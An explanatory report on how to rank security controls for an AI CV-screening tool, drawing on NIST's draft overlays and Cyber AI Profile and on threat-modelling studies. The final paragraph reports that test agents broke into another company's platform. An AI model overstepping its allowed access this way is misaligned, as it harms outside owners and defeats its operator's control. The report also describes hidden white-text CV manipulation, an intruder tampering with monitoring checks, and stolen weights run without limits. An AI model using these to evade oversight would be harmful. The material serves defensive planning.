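| Replace the model after retraining | The data team, which tests the new model on past results | The new model takes over | 4 a year |

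The rejections are fully automated, and the recruiter chooses only among the eight applications she receives.

Retraining belongs on the team's list because a new model changes every later decision, though a team could easily leave it off because no applicant is waiting for it. The data team's test is also limited because the past results cover only people who reached an interview. Those results contain no evidence about anyone the tool wrongly rejected, so retraining can't correct those mistakes, and the model may go on rejecting similar people.

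### Who can write to its data

Before a CV reaches the model, software called a parser turns the file into text and fields, such as skills and years of experience. The parser is a separate data source because a change to it can alter the model's input.

| Source | Who can change it | What one change affects |
|---|---|---|
| CVs | Any applicant | Usually two decisions |
| Job criteria | Four employees in human resources | Every later application for that job |
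| Parser | Its supplier and the data team | Every CV in the affected format |
| Hiring results | Interviewers and managers | Every decision after the next retraining |
| Model and settings | The data team, and anyone who controls the server | Every decision |

A manipulated CV usually affects two decisions. The tool passes exactly eight applications a day, so an unsuitable applicant who gets through takes a suitable applicant's place.

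### Six failures

The team might find these six ways for the system to fail:

- **Manipulated CVs:** applicants copy phrases from the job advert into their CVs in white text, which the parser reads and the recruiter can't see.
- **Corrupted hiring feedback:** a clerk records candidates who withdrew to take another job as having failed the interview, so the retrained model marks down similar people.
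- **Altered criteria:** an employee types ten years' experience instead of one.
- **Parser fault:** after an update, the parser skips the right-hand column of CVs that have two columns.
- **Server compromise:** an intruder takes over the server and changes the tool's decisions.
- **Outage:** the tool stops working and applications pile up.

Only the manipulated CVs and the server compromise need an attacker. Someone could corrupt the feedback or alter the criteria on purpose, but an employee could do the same damage by accident.

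### How many decisions go wrong

The harm formula multiplies the decisions per day by the share that are wrong and the days until someone stops the error. For manipulated CVs, suppose 5% of decisions are wrong for 90 days:

40 × 0.05 × 90 = 180 wrong decisions.

Five per cent of 40 decisions a day is two. One successful manipulated CV a day is enough to reach that, because the tool accepts a weak applicant and rejects a suitable one. This could plausibly go on for 90 days, which makes 180 wrong decisions. The recruiter sees one weak applicant among eight and assumes that the tool made an ordinary mistake, and nobody sees the 90 suitable people it rejected.

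For the server compromise, suppose every decision is wrong, but recruiters complain about the strange selection and the employer stops the tool after three days:

40 × 1 × 3 = 120 wrong decisions.

A two-day outage delays 40 × 2 = 80 decisions and makes none of them wrong.

Manipulation therefore affects more decisions than the server compromise, even though it changes only one in 20. This depends on the 5%. The two are equally bad when the share wrong, s, satisfies

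40 × s × 90 = 120, so s = 120 / 3,600 ≈ 3.3%.

Below 3.3%, or about two successful manipulated CVs every three days, manipulation ranks under server compromise. The team would therefore need a fairly good estimate to be sure of the order.

Counting all 120 decisions as wrong also overstates what the intruder can do. With eight places a day, he can swap at most eight suitable applicants for eight unsuitable ones, which makes 16 wrong decisions a day, or 48 in three days. If we count 48, manipulation would rank higher whenever more than 1.3% of decisions were wrong. Using 120 is still reasonable for planning, because the employer can't tell which decisions the intruder changed and has to make them all again.

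The other three failures work the same way.

| Failure | Share wrong | Days until someone stops it | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated CVs | 5% | 90 | 180 wrong |
| Corrupted hiring feedback | 3% | 130 | 156 wrong |
| Server compromise | 100% | 3 | 120 wrong |
| Parser fault | 8% | 30 | 96 wrong |
| Altered criteria | 25% | 5 | 50 wrong |
| Outage | None | 2 | 80 late |

Corrupted feedback lasts longest because it enters the model at one retraining and, in this example, stays for two quarters. The altered criteria do more damage per day than anything except the intruder, but a recruiter soon notices that every candidate she sees for a junior job has ten years' experience.

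### Finding manipulation in a week

If the employer finds and stops the manipulation after seven days instead of 90, the number of wrong decisions falls to

40 × 0.05 × 7 = 14.

This prevents 166 wrong decisions, or 92% of them, without making the model any more accurate.

A weekly random check of 59 decisions, which takes about four hours, would probably find the problem within a week. The checker has to compare the CV as a person sees it with the text the parser extracted, or she would miss the white text too. The sample should also include rejected applications, because they contain half of the errors.

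An employer of this size could even have someone read all 32 rejections each day. At four minutes each, that would take just over two hours a day, or about 15 hours over seven days. This would use up much of the time the tool saves, and someone reading that many rejections may stop reading them carefully. The sample is probably the better choice here, though that would change if each decision did more harm.

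The employer makes this saving only if it can stop the manipulation once it knows about it. Making the parser discard invisible text would stop this trick, but applicants could still copy phrases from the advert in visible text, and some of them may have the skills they list.

Finding errors early also makes them easier to undo. Suppose each job stays open for 30 days. After a server compromise that lasts three days, the employer can redo all 120 decisions while the jobs are still open. After 90 days of manipulation, it can redo only the last 30 days' decisions, so 120 of the 180 wrong decisions are permanent. If it finds the manipulation after seven days, it can correct all 14 wrong decisions.

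### Two orders for the same controls

To rank controls, the team can match each failure with the control that would reduce it most. The simplest assumption is that every control removes the same share of the harm from its failure, so the controls rank in the same order as the failures. The team also has to weigh late decisions against wrong ones. Here ten late decisions count as one wrong decision, so an outage scores 8 instead of 80.

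| Control | Failure it reduces | Harm per event | Events per year | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sample of decisions against the original CVs | Manipulated CVs | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Have a second person check hiring results before retraining | Corrupted hiring feedback | 156 | 0.5 | 78 |
| Patch the server, secure sign-in and watch for intruders | Server compromise | 120 | 0.05 | 6 |
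| Run test CVs with known answers after every update | Parser fault | 96 | 1 | 96 |
| Have a second person approve changes to criteria | Altered criteria | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Keep spare capacity and a manual procedure | Outage | 8 | 3 | 24 |

The sample check comes first in both orders. Server security drops from third to last because the employer expects a compromise only once in 20 years. Approval of criteria rises from fifth to second because typing errors happen three times a year. Approving a change also takes only a few minutes, so the employer might introduce this control before the others.

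The yearly order is better for deciding how to spend money, but its frequencies are the least reliable numbers in the table. The employer can improve its estimates of harm per event by testing the parser or sampling decisions, but it can't learn from its own history whether a server compromise happens every 20 years or every 50. The figure of 0.05 also applies only if the employer already has ordinary server security. Compromises would probably be much more common without it, so last place in this table is a reason to hold off on buying more server security, but not to remove what is there. The table also doesn't count the theft of applicants' personal data.

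The harm done by a delay can also change the order. If a late decision did as much harm as a wrong one, three outages a year would score 240 and availability controls would come first. They would overtake the sample check once a late decision did more than three-quarters of the harm of a wrong one (180 / 240). A two-day delay seems unlikely to do that much harm, but good candidates might accept other jobs during a delay of several weeks.

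### Ranking again after the first control

The table treats every failure separately, but the sample check helps with several. The person who looks for manipulated CVs would also notice applicants rejected because half of their CV is missing, or strong applicants whom the retrained model has marked down. If she finds these errors after seven days too, the harm from each failure becomes:

| Failure | Harm per event with the sample check | Harm per year with the sample check |
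|---|---|---|
| Server compromise | 120 | 6 |
| Altered criteria | 50 | 150 |
| Parser fault | 22 | 22 |
| Manipulated CVs | 14 | 14 |
| Corrupted hiring feedback | 8 | 4 |
| Outage | 8 | 24 |

This is slightly optimistic for the corrupted feedback. At an error rate of 3%, a sample of 59 has only about an 83% chance of including a wrong decision, so the checker would sometimes need a second week to find one.

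Altered criteria now account for by far the most yearly harm, and server compromise is the worst single event. The check on hiring results, which ranked second by event, has little left to prevent. A team that bought controls in the original order would therefore spend its second budget on a problem the first control had mostly solved. It makes more sense to choose one control, recalculate, and choose the next.

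### FIPS 199 and the assumed baseline

NIST begins with a much coarser measure of harm. Its *Standards for Security Categorization* (FIPS 199) grade the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high.

For the screening tool, the employer might rate a loss of integrity as moderate, because missing out on a job can be serious for an applicant. It might give stolen CVs the same rating, and rate a two-day outage as low. For a system that chose drug doses, the integrity rating could be high, since a wrong dose can kill. These ratings fit the example, where wrong decisions matter more than late ones. But manipulated CVs, corrupted feedback and altered criteria are all losses of integrity, so the ratings don't distinguish between them. The ratings also don't reflect how often a failure happens or how long it lasts.

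In its outline, NIST assumes that the AI system as a whole is moderate-impact and that the organisation has already put in place the moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for such systems drawn from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption.

The outline describes an overlay, which is a set of changes and additions that fits a baseline to a particular use. To build it, NIST matches the attacks in its AI attack catalogue with controls from SP 800-53, works out which of those controls the organisation should already have, and adapts the controls to the use case. So far it has drafted guidance for 11 controls as examples, five of which are already in the moderate baseline: least privilege, baseline configuration, impact analysis, vulnerability scanning and real-time monitoring.

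For these five, the overlay explains what changes when the system uses AI. Under least privilege, for instance, NIST suggests that training pipelines have their own identities and that service accounts can access only specific datasets. The screening employer could let its retraining software read the hiring results but not edit them or the job criteria. Under impact analysis, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It also extends the analysis to software libraries and the data pipeline. An employer following this advice would test the parser after an update.

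NIST therefore puts ordinary server security before the AI-specific additions, while the example's yearly order puts server security last. The two orders are compatible because the employer's estimate of one compromise in 20 years already assumes that ordinary server security is in place, so the example ranks what to add to that baseline.

### Four candidate controls

The outline lists nearly 50 more controls that the overlay might include. Four of them directly concern wrong outputs. NIST gives only their names, so the uses in this table are suggestions for the invented employer.

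| Candidate control | Possible use | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats | Take hiring results only from named interviewers, and CVs only through a form that discards invisible text | False claims that applicants type into the form |
| Information output filtering | Hold back a rejection if the applicant meets every requirement in a separate copy of the advert | Wrong choices among applicants who all meet the requirements |
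| Provenance | Record who entered each hiring result and when, so that the data team can remove bad results before retraining | A wrong result from an authorised person, until somebody questions it |
| Fail-safe procedures | Send a CV to a recruiter when the parser can't read all of it | CVs that the parser misreads without reporting an error |

The employer can't accept CVs only from trusted sources, because it wants applications from strangers. NIST describes the CVs as public-facing input data. The employer can restrict the format of the CVs, but it can restrict the source only for hiring results and criteria.

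None of the four replaces the sample check, because a CV in an approved format, with a known sender and a plausible score, can still take a place from a better applicant. Quality metrics, one of the controls that NIST has drafted in more detail, come closer to doing so. NIST doesn't expect an organisation to deploy a model that fails the organisation's own metrics, and it recommends periodic reviews against them. The employer could make the share of wrong rejections one of its metrics, but it would have to read some rejected applications to measure it.

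The overlay is also less likely to cover ordinary errors, such as the employer's parser skipping a column, because NIST starts from a catalogue of attacks. NIST may cover such errors in its updated guidance on responding to incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering two parts for that guidance, one on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and the other on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

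### Priorities in the draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's overlay project selects and adapts controls without ranking them. Another NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), gives each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework a priority in three areas: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI). One of these outcomes is "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested".

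- **Priority 1, high:** the most critical outcomes for the area, which an organisation should typically address first with the resources it has.
- **Priority 2, moderate:** the outcomes to address next.
- **Priority 3, foundational:** outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent. Megas and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean low priority.

The Profile calls setting these priorities "a subjective exercise" that draws on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. An organisation can raise or lower a priority to suit its needs and tolerance for risk. The Profile has no formula for recalculating the priorities from the employer's figures.

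The Secure column is the relevant one for the screening tool. This table matches each control in the example with a similar outcome and gives the control's place in both original orders.

| Control in the example | Similar outcome in the Profile | Secure priority | Place by event | Place by year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample check | Monitor software, its running environment and data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
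| Second check of hiring results | Manage systems and data throughout their life | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Approval of criteria | Manage configurations | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Test CVs after updates | Manage changes and assess their risk | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Spare capacity | Keep enough resources for availability | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Server patching | Maintain, replace and remove software | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The Profile's priorities are fairly close to the yearly order, except that the Profile ranks the test CVs below the check on hiring results and the example ranks them above it. The order by event differs more from the priorities, mainly because it puts server security third and approval of criteria fifth. This comparison is not evidence that either order is right, since the employer's figures are invented and another reader might match the controls with different outcomes.

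The reasons behind the priorities are more informative. Megas and colleagues say that data quality can be especially important for systems that make automated decisions, because it keeps mistakes and bad data from spreading. They also list "error-amplifying feedback loops" among the ways AI systems can go wrong, and such a loop could occur in a tool that retrains on data about the people it selected. Both points in the Profile are consistent with the first two ranking questions.

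The example puts patching last because the employer expects few compromises. The draft also puts software maintenance at the bottom of its scale in the Secure column, with a 3, but its reason is that standard cybersecurity practices apply, meaning that AI adds nothing special to the task. In the Thwart column, the same outcome gets a 1, the top of the scale, because attackers who use AI could target badly maintained code.

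Server security doesn't have a single priority either. In the Secure column, managing identities and applying least privilege get a 1, monitoring networks gets a 2, and authenticating users gets a 3. The Profile therefore doesn't rank server compromise last for an employer.

The two methods also have a more basic difference in what they rank. In its Secure column, the Profile gives an outcome the same priority for every AI system, whether the system rejects job applicants or suggests a newsletter title. The ranking in the example is based on how many of the tool's 40 daily decisions go wrong. The example's sample check also goes further than the monitoring that Megas and colleagues describe, which looks for hostile inputs and abnormal behaviour. A day on which the tool passes eight applications and rejects 32 would look normal to that monitoring, even if one of the eight wrongly took another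 applicant's place.

### Where the two projects stand

Both projects are unfinished. NIST planned to release drafts of the overlay series' overview and predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, its project page still had the January outline and no announcement of a later draft.

NIST's project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the rule applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST hasn't changed documents it had already issued,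 so the January outline still refers to predictive AI, while the project page lists the same use case as predictive SI. Despite the new name, the overlays aren't limited to very advanced systems, and a model that scores CVs is still one of the examples.

The Cyber AI Profile may lose its priorities altogether. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and some reviewers asked how it had chosen the levels and why one outcome could have different priorities in different areas. In NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which it prepared for a working session in April, the agency set out four options:

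- keep the three levels and define them better
- add a fourth level for work that should come before everything else
- replace the levels with a rating of how much AI changes ordinary security practice, from minimal to substantial
- drop the priorities and keep only the explanations.

NIST preferred to drop the priorities. It argued that priorities differ between, say, a hospital and a shop, could conflict with those in other profiles, and would soon be out of date. It also worried that a security team might struggle to get money for something essential if NIST had given it the lowest of three priorities.

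These are good reasons not to publish one order for everybody. The screening example supports them, because its order changed with the assumed frequencies and again after the first control. But dropping the levels would leave small organisations with 106 outcomes and no suggestion of where to start. The rating of how much AI changes ordinary practice might help them more, and it would describe many of the current 3s more accurately than "foundational" does.

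*NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025) reported that NIST planned to publish the Profile's first full public draft in 2026. In August 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarised a January meeting meant to inform that draft. Participants had raised the Profile's stability over time and asked for specific, risk-based guidance, including use cases. An employer using the December 2025 priorities in the meantime should record the version and its own reasons for each choice, because the next version may not include the priority numbers.

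## How reliable is the ranking, and when does server compromise still come first?

If an employer records its reasons for each priority, other people can check them. But two careful analysts may list different threats for the same system, or score the same threat differently, so the order of the controls can depend partly on who did the analysis. Researchers have measured this disagreement, mostly for ordinary software.

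### Do analysts find the same threats?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, tested how well 57 master's students in computer science could use STRIDE, the checklist of six threat types. Over three years, the students worked in 14 teams and analysed a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. Each team drew a data flow diagram, matched the diagram's elements to the six threat types, looked up specific threats in a catalogue and described those that applied. Experts counted each team's correct, incorrect and missed threats.

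In the first two years, on average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied. The third-year teams analysed a version that already had some security controls. Of the threats they reported, 76% were correct, and they found 31% of those that applied. A threat on such a list is therefore probably real, but one that isn't listed may well be real too.

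The teams' results also varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time didn't find more correct threats. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A company therefore can't tell how many threats a team missed from its confidence or the hours it worked.

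The participants were students who all analysed the same system. Scandariato and colleagues also counted every missed threat in the catalogue equally, whether trivial or serious. Missing 64% of threats might have little effect on a ranking if the teams had found the most serious ones.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing this in an industrial case study that compared a "risk-first" technique with a "risk-last" one. Participants who used the risk-first technique found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. Those who used the risk-last technique found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. This supports asking about harm at the start of an analysis, although the priorities were people's judgements rather than records of harm.

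### Threat modelling for AI

Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, warn that engineers who apply ordinary security practice to applications built on language models are likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to the model. Several methods and tools try to address this problem. In ThreatFinderAI, for example, the user diagrams the system using a library of AI components, and the tool looks up threats to each component in published catalogues.

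Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) evaluated the tool in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. Four experts first analysed a planned platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it, and found 44 threats. Seven people with no security background then analysed the same platform with the tool. Two were data scientists, three had degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one had studied law. The experts judged that four of the seven, including the pharmacist, had identified all the relevant threats.

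This is a good result for novices, but the tool made the task easier. Its catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 from the experts' list, so participants only had to recognise threats, not think of them. Anyone who accepted all 96 would also have matched the experts. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats each participant kept, and no novices did the task without the tool.

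A later study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found large gaps in ThreatFinderAI. The researchers applied it and two other methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with an edition of OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant.

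| Risk | How many of the three methods found it |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 |
| Unbounded consumption, such as requests that use up computing power | 3 |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None |
| Improper output handling | None |
| Excessive agency, meaning too much power to act | None |
| Leakage of the system instructions | None |
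| Misinformation | None |

Excessive agency and misinformation correspond closely to the ranking's questions about automated decisions and harm from wrong outputs. A team could therefore follow any of these methods carefully and still leave out much of what the ranking depends on. The team should answer the three questions separately and use the methods to look for attacks it has missed.

These gaps come from one system. The researchers also matched the threats to OWASP's risks themselves and left out unclear matches, so the results may understate what the methods cover. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods, but only after reading a report of the results. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest marks and rated all three methods lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour.

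None of these studies followed a system after the analysis to see whether the top-ranked threats did the most harm.

### Do analysts give the same scores?

Analysts who agree on a threat may still score it differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four software flaws each, from a set of eight. The study focused on three ratings that experienced users had described as difficult. One of them, Scope, records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws used to test Scope, about 60% of participants chose one answer and 40% the other.

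Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity band. This doesn't mean that 68% of the scores changed. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 moved to a different band, which is 43%. If each score has a 43% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of two changes is

1 − 0.57² ≈ 68%.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well participants scored vulnerabilities. Those who used the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it, so reading it would be an easy improvement for many teams.

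The study probably overstates the disagreement in a typical company, because it focused on difficult ratings and people scored alone. Participants reported that about ten people usually take part in an assessment at work. The study also used CVSS version 3.1, and version 4.0 has replaced Scope with separate ratings for other affected systems.

However, Wunder and colleagues didn't test agreement on the integrity rating, which matters most for wrong outputs. They left out the confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings because these depend heavily on context. Participants complained 67 times that missing context made these impact ratings unclear, compared with 20 times for the three ratings in the study. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so any disagreement about impact carries over, and its own ten factors require further judgement.

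Most participants still considered CVSS useful. One liked its questions but disliked its scoring. That is a sensible attitude to a ranking by harm too, because the answers can reveal a missing control even when nobody trusts the final number.

Two people can estimate the harm separately and discuss only the differences that would change the order. If each estimate might be up to three times too high or too low, one problem has to look more than nine times as harmful as another before their order is certain. In the shop's earlier comparison, fraudulent emails cost €30,000 a year and a stolen password €2,000, a ratio of 15, so the emails would stay first. In the screening example, manipulated CVs affected 180 decisions a year and altered criteria 150, a difference far too small to settle their order.

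### Cox's criticism of risk grids

Many teams use a risk grid, or risk matrix, to avoid estimating exact amounts. They place each risk in a category for likelihood and another for severity, and the cell where the two meet gives the priority. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such grids can put risks in the wrong order even when every risk is in the right categories.

His simplest case is a grid with two categories on each axis. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5.

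| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Likelihood below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

On the grid, a risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 is low, while one with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.10 is medium. The grid therefore ranks the second risk higher, although multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.24 for the first and only 0.051 for the second, a nearly fivefold difference.

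The problem is worse when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75:

| Likelihood | Severity | Product | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |

Under this assumption, every low risk has a product above 0.125 and every medium risk has a product of 0.125 or less. A team that started with the medium risks would always be starting with the smaller ones, so choosing at random would work better. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes in its explanation of Cox's argument that the assumed pattern is quite common in practice. It is also likely in AI systems. For example, the shop's agent might make wrong payments of €80 every day, while an expensive break-in happens once in many years.

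Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81). The grid still ranked the actual infections reasonably, since those it rated medium were riskier than those it rated low. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented cases that fitted the general pattern.

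Vatanpour and colleagues' grid was much finer than Cox's example, with six levels of frequency and five of severity, but its low category still included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They conclude that people can keep using grids to inform decisions but shouldn't rely on them alone. A team ranking controls can therefore use a grid to separate obviously large risks from obviously small ones, but should estimate the harm directly when two risks are in the same or neighbouring categories.

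Estimating amounts avoids Cox's reversals, but the amounts may be wrong. In a second test of ThreatFinderAI, von der Assen and colleagues helped a law firm assess a plan to have a language model draft objection letters. The firm estimated that a leak of personal data might cost it customers zero to five times in ten years, with a loss of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. Multiplying the midpoints gives

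2.5 × 300,000 = 750,000 francs.

The tool's simulation gave a middle estimate of 1.8 million francs. This figure depends heavily on how the tool converts the ranges into probabilities, as well as on the firm's guesses. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because there is too little data on AI risks.

### Should a safety assessment lead?

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, raises a more basic objection, which would remain even if all analysts agreed. She argues that security threat modelling is unsuited to measuring the harm an AI system causes, because security work protects a system from its surroundings. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, so a safety assessment should lead if harm is the main concern. It starts with hazards (conditions that can lead to harm) and rates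 the severity and likelihood of each.

Whether an analyst starts with attackers or with hazards can affect which harms they find. Suppose a lender uses a model designed to keep defaults as low as possible, and it rejects almost everybody on a short-term contract. The model is meeting its target and nobody has attacked it, so an analyst who starts with attackers may have nothing to write down. Starting with hazards would lead the analyst to ask what happens to people who could have repaid a loan but can't get one.

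Khlaaf recommends describing a system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. The idea comes from self-driving vehicles, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. For the refund agent, the conditions might be that the shop sold the goods itself and the customer paid in euros. The agent would pass any other claim to a clerk. Khlaaf also wants a separate assessment for each use of a general model, which fits a ranking that starts with decisions.

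Khlaaf also doubts failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers use it for hardware parts that fail randomly at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of design flaws. This is another reason to distrust the occurrence ratings in the refund agent's table. A safety assessment doesn't remove the difficulty of estimating likelihood either, and she describes doing so for AI failures as an open problem.

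Her objection is strongest against threat models that consider only attackers. The harm question in this ranking also covers ordinary errors, so the ranking already includes part of a safety assessment. It would still be sensible to follow her order and identify the harm first, then ask which data sources and people could cause it.

The reply to Khlaaf's objection is that security analysis can inform a safety assessment, as she herself accepts. She treats a threat as one type of hazard and notes that an attacker who compromises a system may manipulate its model to cause harm.

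Security analysts can also correct a common mistake in safety calculations. Suppose a hospital has two automatic checks on drug doses, each of which misses one wrong dose in 1,000. If the checks fail independently, both miss the same wrong dose only once in a million times:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

An intruder who can change both checks can make them fail together. If he controlled them on one day in 10,000, the chance that both would miss a wrong dose would be about 100 times higher. A safety engineer who considered only accidental failures would miss this risk.

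### The case for putting the server first

The same argument supports ranking server security higher than the screening example did. There, an intruder made every decision wrong, and recruiters noticed after three days and 120 wrong decisions. A more patient intruder could change only 5% of decisions and alter the records used in the weekly sample check. If this went on for 90 days, it would cause 180 wrong decisions, as many as the manipulated CVs did. The sample check, which the employer ranked first, would also give false reassurance. To prevent this, the employer could keep a copy of the CVs and decisions where nobody who controls the screening server can change them.

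Theft is a more serious gap because the three ranking questions don't cover confidentiality. An intruder could copy 10,000 CVs without changing any decisions, and the harm formula would give zero. An intruder who copied the model's parameters (its weights) could run the model without the operator's limits, or search for inputs that fool it without the operator seeing the attempts. The operator can't reverse a theft the way it can restore altered data from a backup. A team should therefore add a fourth question about what somebody could copy from the system and what harm would follow.

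The law firm put confidentiality first. It considered wrong letters less critical because an adviser would check every letter before using it. Staff could also write the letters by hand if the system stopped working. Relying on the adviser's check is sound as long as the adviser finds the mistakes, which a firm should test by planting errors in some letters.

But putting confidentiality first isn't quite the same as putting the server first. The firm was most concerned that customers' data would leak through the text it sent to the model, or that sensitive or copyrighted material would appear in the letters. Patching its own server would not replace its main remedies, which were to remove personal details before the text reached the model and to review the output.

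Server security also looks less valuable than it is when a company ranks each system separately. Suppose ten AI systems share one administrator account, and somebody breaks into it once in 20 years and does €4,000 of harm in each system, or €200 a year per system. A second sign-in step costs €500 a year and prevents 90% of this harm. No single team would buy it to save €180 a year, but the company should, because it saves €1,800 a year across all ten systems.

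Controls against server compromise should usually come first under any of these conditions:

- **Ordinary server security is missing.** The screening example assumed that it was in place, but a server with a default password might not last a week.
- **An intruder could control both the outputs and the checks on them.** The team can then no longer rely on its estimate of the detection delay.
- **One account or server controls many important systems.** The company has to add up the harm across all of them.
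- **The data or the model's parameters are worth more than the decisions.** This is most likely when people check the outputs effectively and the system holds medical records or an expensive model.
- **An intruder could stop a service that people need at once.** Ambulance dispatch without a manual procedure is an example.

If none of these holds, a ranking by wrong outputs is the better guide to which control to add next. The refund agent might run on a well-protected server with little to steal, but a stranger can still email it and get €500. The screening example is less clear because manipulated CVs did more harm per event than the careless intruder only if more than about 3.3% of decisions were wrong.

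The operator of an agent that can reach other computers also has to consider other people's servers, because the agent's own actions can compromise them. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The operator's decision list should include every command the agent can send to an outside machine, and the harm estimate should include the losses of that machine's owner. Limiting the agent's network access protects other organisations' servers, which patching the operator's own server wouldn't do.
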